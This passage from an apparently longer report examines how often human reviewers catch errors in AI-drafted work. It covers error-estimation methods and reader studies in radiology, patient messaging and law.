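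Suppose two reviewers separately check the same batch of drafts. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 20, with 10 errors on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 30, or a third. If he finds a third of all errors, his 20 are a third of the total, so the batch contains 60. Between them the reviewers found 40 different errors (30 + 20 − 10), which leaves 20 that both missed. In general:

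Total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp derive exact formulas for a closely related case in which each searcher stops after a preset number of finds. For these figures, the formulas give an average of 29 missed errors with a standard deviation of 17, so the true number could easily be as low as 12 or higher than 40.

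A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a batch contains 80 errors, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 24 errors, 20 easy and four hard. About 10.4 appear on both lists, and nearly all of those are easy. The formula then gives a total of about 55 instead of 80. In the formula, a large overlap implies that the reviewers found most of the errors, but here the overlap is large because they found the same easy ones. Errors that neither reviewer could find have no effect on the estimate.

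Briand and colleagues measured how large this bias is. NASA software professionals had inspected documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects, and the researchers applied several versions of capture-recapture to every possible team of inspectors. The standard estimate was typically 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. The researchers concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

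El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about pairs. In their simulations, using a version of the two-person estimate to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Even an estimate that is too low can be high enough to show that a document needs more work.

Reviewers who influence each other, or who rely on the same information, make the bias worse. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in counts of disease. The doctors who code a case in the French hospital database often also report it to other registers, so the lists overlap too much and the estimated number of cases is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources. Similarly, when two radiologists see the same AI tags, the tags may draw both of them towards the same findings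 and away from those the AI missed.

False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If five of the first reviewer's 30 findings are not errors, and the second reviewer did not flag them, the correct total is 50 (25 × 20/10) rather than 60. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, a study of a computer-checked mathematical proof. Of their search tool's matches, 82% were correct, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The two biases can partly cancel, but not reliably.

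### Appeals, complaints and later outcomes

Appeals and complaints are easy for researchers to collect, and they concern real decisions that had consequences. They also reveal errors that an organisation's own staff do not want to find. However, they depend on someone outside the organisation noticing the error and thinking it is worth the effort to object.

In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) measured how many adverse events go unreported. Doctors and nurses had reviewed 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals and identified 498 adverse events. The researchers searched the same hospitals' complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports for those events and found only 18 (3.6%). None of these cases involved AI, and an adverse event is not always an error, since some harm is unavoidable. Reported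 events were not clearly more severe or more preventable than unreported ones, but 18 cases are too few to rule out a difference.

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, also doesn't measure what share of all decisions are wrong or what share of the wrong ones appeals correct. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 of 1,000 claims. Ten patients appeal, and the eight who were wrongly denied win. The overturn rate is 80%, but the insurer wrongly denied 10% of all claims, and appeals corrected 8% of those wrong denials.

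Later outcomes can expose errors that every reviewer missed. Researchers retrieve earlier scans of patients diagnosed with cancer and look for signs that the radiologist could have reported. In a 1981 study listed in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 40% of chest X-rays from people later diagnosed with lung cancer showed a lesion that the report had not mentioned.

Knowing the outcome changes what people see. In a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women with breast cancer, radiologists who reread the images blind found evidence of cancer in 41%, while those who knew about the later diagnosis found it in 75%. Without a blind rereading, an outcome study will therefore count as the original reader's errors many cancers that a careful colleague would also have missed.

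Outcomes can also take years to appear. In another of the listed studies, one lung cancer was visible in retrospect on an X-ray taken 53 months earlier, and a vendor may replace its model many times in that period. Many errors never produce an outcome that anyone can trace to them. A healthy patient who has an unnecessary follow-up scan doesn't appear in a study of missed cancers, and a client can win a case despite a bad brief.

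### Edit rates, approval rates and review times

Organisations often track figures that their software already records. Williams cites a New York State Bar Association report that advises legal aid organisations to monitor the percentage of AI outputs that reviewers accept at first review. Williams warns that a high percentage may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

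The percentage of drafts approved unaltered does not show how many errors get past a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors from a tool that gets 10% of drafts wrong corrects 40 drafts in 1,000, as does a reviewer who catches every error from a tool that gets 4% wrong. If they change nothing else, both approve 96% of drafts unaltered, but the first misses 60 errors and the second misses none.

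Edit rates have the same weakness, and they also don't distinguish corrections from changes of wording. A doctor who rewrites every AI draft in her own style can have a high edit rate and still miss a wrong dose.

Review times are slightly more informative, since a very short one, like the Cigna doctors' 1.2 seconds, rules out a real check. But a longer time doesn't prove that anyone checked the draft, because a reviewer who had it open for four minutes may have been on the phone.

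### What counts as an error

A further difficulty with all five designs is that the error rate depends on what counts as an error, and more than one definition is legitimate. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 scans that trainee radiologists reported overnight. Senior radiologists found a discrepancy in 14.5% of the reports, but only 5.6% had one that would have altered the patient's treatment.

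Fox and colleagues examined this effect in a census of three commercial AI scribes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. 618 findings survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

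The researchers then took 115 of the notes and judged the same 1,295 possible errors by four standards:

| Standard | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| First AI model, told to reject a finding if it defensibly could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second AI model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
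| First AI model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows use the same model, notes and transcripts. Changing only the instruction raised the share of faulty notes from 28% to almost 97%.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which findings the AI panel had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests that few of the 618 upheld findings are false alarms. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 findings that the panel had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the panel had rejected many genuine errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is real. The second would be a form of automation bias within the audit itself, and the study cannot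 rule it out.

The panel's strict standard also made it more likely to uphold some kinds of error than others. The panel upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, which a model can check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of proposed omissions, which require a judgement about what the note should have included. Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld findings, compared with 54–86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. Some of this gap comes from whether researchers count omissions as a share of errors or of notes. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians reported in a pilot using their own AI-drafted notes.

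No doctor reviewed the notes before the count, so the 31.3% is an estimate of how many drafts are faulty, not of how many errors get past a reviewer. It may also be too high for hospitals that connect a scribe to the patient's record, which would supply names and dates. Without the invented identities and dates, the figure is 24.8%.

A comparison of AI-assisted and unaided work is fairer when both are judged by the same standard, but the size of the difference may still depend on which standard is used. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the generous instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worse scribes swapped places in the ranking. A hospital choosing between scribes, or between a scribe and its own doctors, should therefore decide which errors matter before counting them.

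### Certifying a low error rate

If an auditor checks n drafts and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so an organisation that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below its target must find no errors in a sample of about three divided by the target. That is about 300 drafts for a target of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If the sample contains one error, the required size rises to about 4.7 divided by the target, or roughly 470 drafts for 1%. The same rule applies to signed work, where the auditor counts errors that escaped review instead of errors in drafts.

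The rule assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she notices only 65%, the average in the adverse-event study, 300 drafts in which she finds no errors support a claim of 1.5% rather than 1%, and certifying 1% takes about 460 such drafts. The calculation leaves out errors that no auditor would recognise, however large the sample.

Lawyers are far from having such evidence. Williams borrows three measures from engineering risk analysis: how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Existing studies of legal AI measure the first. In one that Williams cites, commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. Williams found no studies that grade how severe the errors are or measure how easily they can be detected. Liu and colleagues' results show which errors are difficult for AI checkers to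 detect, but not which ones lawyers miss. For some tools, lawyers know roughly how often drafts contain errors, but not what share of those errors reviewers catch, so they cannot calculate how many get past review.

Williams identifies one exception in electronic discovery, where software searches a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. People label a random sample and use it to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, and courts have accepted this evidence for more than a decade. Williams thinks the method doesn't carry over to AI-written briefs, because each brief is unique and checking one can take as much work as writing it.

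Uniqueness is the weaker of these objections. A firm that files hundreds of similar motions can audit a random sample and report what share contain an error, although a judge can't use that share to determine whether a particular motion is sound. The time required is harder to avoid. If checking thirty authorities takes five hours, as assumed earlier, auditing 300 such briefs would take 1,500 hours, not including any search for missing cases.

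## Experiments in which radiologists read images with AI advice

Radiology is one of the few professions in which researchers can directly measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. They can select images with an established diagnosis, control what AI advice the radiologist sees, and count how often the radiologist follows incorrect advice.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologist then chose one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experience figures below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals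 About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which averages about 27% across all 27 readers. At every level of experience, the radiologists also gave a wrong rating in about one in five cases where the system's suggestion was correct, so they were not simply copying it. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to needless biopsies. They rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

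In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The simulation is the least worrying limitation, since the radiologists believed the system was real. But the researchers chose which suggestions to falsify, whereas a real AI may err mostly on films that people also find difficult. Radiologists might also take more care when a mistake could hurt a patient, and the experiment can't rule that out.

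The high error rate inflates the number of escaped errors, and it may also raise the catch rate. Readers who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one, and would then catch an even smaller share in practice. Researchers could test this by giving similar readers systems with different error rates, or different amounts of time per film. Dratsch and colleagues did neither, nor did the later reader studies below.

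The radiologists in the study also never read the films without advice, so some of the fall could have come from harder films in the group with wrong suggestions. This is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a second experiment, which avoids some of these problems. A team in Milan led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with a real AI's recommendations, and finally with heat maps added to show which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time (65 of 180 cases) when the advice came before their own reading, and 33.9% of the time when it came afterwards. The effect is smaller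 than in Dratsch's experiment, although the measures differ, because a reader who rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong category.

With heat maps, the readers followed the altered advice only 17.8% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the heat maps came in the last session. Dratsch's interface also offered a heat map, as the images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, but his readers still followed wrong suggestions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that heat maps can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

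People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labelled as coming from a human expert as when it was labelled as coming from AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines second readers, who review a first reader's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if it came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Dratsch's result therefore still shows that wrong advice misleads radiologists at every level of experience, but not that they trust machines more than colleagues.

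### Radiologists who give good advice too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that accurate AI often doesn't make radiologists more accurate, as it would if they always relied too heavily on it. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their performance, but the predictions made no difference on average.

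Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The first was adjusting their own assessments too little towards the AI's prediction, which researchers call automation neglect. The second was treating the prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same image.

A made-up example shows why independence matters. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then reports an equally strong sign. If its evidence is independent, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the AI has only detected the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, and a radiologist who says 64% has counted the shadow twice.

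Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also reports automation neglect.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the public data from the experiment, which cover 227 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings. Measured against a panel of five experts, the radiologists were 90.09% accurate without AI and 90.61% accurate with it, so they made about 5% fewer errors with AI.

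That average combines radiologists who gained from AI advice with others who did worse with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more because they had more mistakes to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones, whose average confidence was closer to how often they were right, gained more. In Martin's model, a radiologist one standard deviation below the mean in accuracy and one above it in calibration gains about 1.7 percentage points from AI, while one with the opposite traits loses about 0.7. It makes sense that calibration helps, because deciding when to take advice requires knowing when one is likely to be wrong.

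However, the evidence for calibration is fragile. The association is no longer statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists or with another common measure of calibration. Martin notes that Yu and colleagues, in an earlier analysis of the data, found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who benefits.

Agarwal's and Dratsch's results can both be right. Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite category from a system that had just been correct ten times in a row, while Agarwal's saw a prediction they could weigh against their own estimate. The same reader can also both reject good advice and accept bad advice. Dratsch's readers rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked with Agarwal on the experiment, described the same mixture of deference and neglect to Radiology Today. This complicates oversight,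 because urging radiologists to be more sceptical would probably also lead them to reject some of the AI's corrections that they now accept.

### Why experience helps with some errors

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases as text, including descriptions of the imaging findings, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each trainee saw a sound estimate for some cases and, for others, an estimate that differed from the sound one by 33 to 80 percentage points.

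Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also seem to have recognised the wrong estimates, as their median confidence in them was one out of five, compared with three for the junior residents.

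A rotation in breast imaging probably doesn't solve the problem, since Dratsch's very experienced readers, with more than ten years of mammography, still lost 37 percentage points of accuracy. The residents had a different task, because a resident who reads that a lump has spiky edges and then sees a cancer risk of 20% needs only medical knowledge to notice the conflict, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to see the lump first. The estimates in the residents' study were also badly wrong, typically by 41 percentage points. The study had ten residents in each group and no readings without AI, so it is better evidence that junior and senior trainees differ than of how well senior trainees would check real images.

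Experience also protected readers of real scans when the AI raised a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each reader saw every scan once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Three junior residents were certain that the vessel was harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it. Three specialists in brain imaging were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

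The software also helped readers find aneurysms. The junior residents found 69% of them on their own and all of them with AI. The share found by all nine readers rose from 88% to 97%, while their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had found real aneurysms or raised false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence about aneurysms the software overlooks.

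Being responsible for the result can push radiologists towards accepting the AI's findings. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. In Kim's study, that would mean an unnecessary scan or a more invasive examination. A sign-off makes radiologists careful about overruling the software, but not necessarily about checking whether it is right.

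### Editing a report that AI has drafted

When AI writes the whole report, the radiologist has to check many statements at once. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study led by Eun Kyoung Hong in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start of the experiment to 19.3 at the end. The share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones. The reading times reflect how the radiologists changed with practice rather than how much time AI saves over working alone, because they compare earlier with later use of the tool.

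If the AI didn't change, its drafts should have been about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. The radiologists' behaviour did change. They may have learnt to leave harmless wording alone while still correcting every error, or they may have kept rewording as before but missed errors they would once have corrected. If 30% of the drafts contained an error and the radiologists caught them all at first, their catch rate under the second explanation would have fallen to 81% by the end.

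Hong and colleagues caution that the rise in approvals may not have affected the accuracy of the final reports. Seeded errors at the start and end of the experiment would have helped to show whether it did. The same uncertainty arises in live hospital use, where *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that disagreement with an AI tool fell sharply at first, and that the fall could reflect either learning or automation bias.

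In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's. When they changed the rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, trusting the AI more was the main reason. Residents who cited an overlooked finding had looked at the image again, but those who cited trust may not have.

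*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot with 20 chest CT scans. The researchers used GPT-4 to build simulated AI drafts from the original reports and to insert one to three errors in half of the drafts. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports from either a standard template or one of these drafts. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

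The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The 30 reports that began as AI drafts contained eight significant errors, and the 29 that began as templates contained 11. The AI drafts started with an average of at least 0.5 planted errors each, and the signed versions averaged 0.27 significant errors, planted or not. If all the planted errors were clinically significant, the readers must have caught at least 46% of them, and probably more.

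This is encouraging evidence that people can correct AI drafts while saving time, but it comes from only three readers, and the difference between eight errors and 11 could easily be due to chance. One reader's average time rose. Four of the seven researchers also worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which drew attention to invented findings but did not help readers notice missing ones.

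### Cancers missed with and without the AI

When a radiologist misses a cancer while using AI, the AI may have contributed to the error, or the cancer may have been too faint for that radiologist to see anyway. To tell these apart, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm.

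For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the software raised a false alarm, they did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% of the women instead of 21%. The experienced readers could dismiss a mark on harmless tissue, as Kim's specialists did, but they were misled when the software left a cancer unmarked.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that readers searched less thoroughly when the software did not highlight the right place. Eye-tracking data provide some support. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes stopped to look 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 without it. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had found before.

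Alternatively, the software may have made the readers more reluctant to call anyone back, which would explain why detection and false alarms both fell. If so, some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern: AI support reduced the share of cancers detected by 7%, raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 28%, and cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Both explanations could be true, and Taib's study is too small to separate them. Its readers also had little experience with AI and always worked without it first.

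AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an experiment in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers regarded this as a benefit, and it can be useful when the software is right. But the same shift in attention could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer in an area the software didn't flag.

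By Taib's figures, the typical reader working alone overlooked 29% of the cancers that the software missed. With AI, the figure was 61%. Nearly half of the misses with AI would therefore probably have occurred anyway, and the rest came from reading with the software. This split is approximate because the figures are medians, which don't subtract exactly, and because a reader who misses a cancer one day may find it on another.

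Radiologists reading without AI can miss large objects as well as faint lesions. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it.

Dratsch's experiment allows only an estimate of the same division, because nobody read the films unaided. The estimate assumes that each reader copied the suggestion on some share of the films and judged the rest independently, and that the films with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. The share copied is then the accuracy with correct suggestions minus the accuracy with wrong ones. This gives 60% for the inexperienced readers, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced. The implied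 accuracy without advice is 49%, 57% and 72%, so wrong suggestions would have lowered the three groups' accuracy by 30, 32 and 27 percentage points. The drop is nearly as large for the most experienced readers because, although they copied less, they had more correct judgements to lose.

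## Experiments on checking AI-written medical and legal drafts

A radiologist who doubts an AI tag can look at the image again. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient, or a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted memo, starts from prose that already reads like a finished answer. The draft may leave out a symptom the patient mentioned in passing or fail to cite a relevant case.

### Four faulty replies to patients

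Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care doctors in the United States receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients. Many hospitals now offer these doctors AI-written replies to edit and send. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues gave 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply, to 20 practising doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Four of the drafts contained a planted error.

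One draft misspelt a medication's name. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third understated how urgently a patient with signs of a possible blood clot needed care. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment. To notice these errors, a doctor had to read the draft carefully, know the current vaccination guidance, or think about the symptoms in the patient's message.

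Of the 20 doctors, 13 to 15 missed each error, a catch rate of 25–35%. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35–45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. So at least four doctors per message edited the draft but left the error in.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a survey taken afterwards, in which 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, 75% said they were safe to use and 70% said they were accurate. Of the 20 doctors, 19 had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one.

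Four of the 18 drafts contained a planted error, and the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, so roughly 15% of the messages they sent still contained one. The share of errors they caught is more informative than the 15% figure, because the researchers chose how many drafts had errors, but it is based on only four errors. The researchers also didn't have doctors answer the same messages without a draft, so the simulation can't show how many of the errors in the sent messages resulted from using AI drafts. A doctor writing her own reply may make some of the same errors, for example by remembering the same outdated vaccine rule.

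An earlier study in cancer care compared replies written with and without an AI draft. According to TechTarget, six radiation oncologists answered questions from a set of 100 hypothetical patient messages and also edited replies drafted by GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to what the doctors wrote unaided. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

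The resemblance doesn't show how many errors the replies contained, and some of what the oncologists kept was explanation that patients might find useful. The risk is that the draft leaves out something important. If it doesn't tell a patient to go to hospital, the doctor has to think of that unprompted while reading a page of reasonable advice. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Bitterman, one of the researchers, calls a human in the loop "an essential safety step" but warns that it is not enough by itself.

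### Why proofreaders found most of 150 errors

Doctors can do much better than this when they check a text. In a test described in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, researchers took 200 reports from one hospital and put 150 errors into 100 of them. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and other mistakes. Six radiologists then looked for them, and the two senior radiologists found 89.3%. According to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, the two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) and the two residents found 80% on average. GPT-4 found 82.7% on the same task.

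Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these results and those of the patient-message simulation. Even for a message on which seven of 20 doctors caught the error, the true catch rate is probably no higher than about 59%. But the two experiments differed in at least four ways, and neither varied any of the four, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork.

The radiologists were told only to find errors, while the primary care doctors were answering patients and checking the drafts along the way. The misspelt medication is the best clue that this difference mattered. Spelling mistakes were among the errors the radiologists were looking for, and noticing one takes little medical judgement, yet at least 13 of the 20 primary care doctors left it in. The simulation measured only what doctors corrected, so some of them may have seen the mistake and thought it too trivial to fix.

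The type of error probably also affects whether reviewers catch it, although the simulation gives little sign of this. Only five doctors dealt with the missed ketoacidosis, but the other three errors got through almost as often. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives better evidence. It reports 0.27 errors per draft among drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they passed over. The errors in the used drafts were more often subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not sending a patient for urgent care or not considering other diagnoses. Clinicians seem to have avoided visibly bad drafts and let through relatively more errors like the missed ketoacidosis. The used drafts may also have answered easier questions, which would lower their error rate even if clinicians checked poorly.

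Errors were also more common in the proofreading test, where half of the reports contained at least one, compared with 22% of the patient messages. The researchers who ran the simulation suspect that a run of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. Lijo's search model, in which reviewers stop once the chance of a remaining error falls to a fixed level, gives a rough idea of how much error frequency could matter. In this model, doctors who miss two-thirds of the errors when 22% of drafts are faulty stop when that chance is about 15%. If they stopped at the same level when half the drafts were faulty, they would catch about 70% of the errors.

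On this calculation, frequency alone could account for most of the gap. However, the model assumes that reviewers know the error rate, and these doctors could only have guessed it. Errors in AI drafts are also not always rare. Biro and Ratwani describe a second simulation, in which physicians and researchers read 11 scripted consultations aloud to two AI scribes. Errors, most often omissions, appeared in 31 of the 44 resulting notes, and the physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

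Access to sources is the least convincing explanation for this gap. Without seeing the scan, a radiologist can find a spelling mistake or a report that switches from the left lung to the right. The primary care doctors had the patient's message and did worse. Sources matter more when the draft leaves something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI checkers for clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. That range is close enough to the result for patient messages that it may come from the same simulation, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. A proper test would give the source to one group of doctors and withhold it from another.

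The same study suggests that planted errors may be too easy to find. One AI checker scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on a set physicians curated. If people show the same pattern, the 80–89% from the proofreading test is probably higher than radiologists would achieve on errors in real reports.

### Does AI help law students do better work?

Experiments in law have mostly measured whether AI improves the finished work, not how many of the AI's errors a reviewer catches. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first randomised trial, in which law students completed legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

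Later tools improved quality more. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. At two law schools, 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, using each tool for two tasks and no AI for the other two (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity by a statistically significant 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

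Students who used Vincent did not hand in more hallucinations, such as invented cases, than students without AI. Vincent's maker, vLex, says in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool produced fewer hallucinations than the students did. Schwarcz and colleagues' more cautious wording is safer to rely on. The finding is encouraging for students and the tool working together, but without a count of the hallucinations in Vincent's drafts, we can't tell whether the tool invented little or the students checked well.

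In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz looked at something a reviewer depends on, which is understanding the law well enough to see that a draft is wrong. They expected students who let AI read the sources for them to understand less. Their trial at the University of Minnesota had about 100 second- and third-year students, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out its four stages:

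| Task | Time limit | Group using AI from the outset | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the legal rule in five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a new set of facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

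In the first task, the researchers told the AI group to read the sources and check the AI's summary against them. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, these students wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better than the comparison group's, and they finished sooner. They did no worse on the closed-book questions. In the third task, when no one could use AI, they did better than the comparison group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

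Schwarcz argues in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI helped the students understand the rule. His evidence is that the AI users' advantage on the third task disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. But students had that memo with them during the third task, so those who had used AI may have been working from better notes, which would produce the same statistical pattern. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and the trial's main finding on those questions is that AI did no harm.

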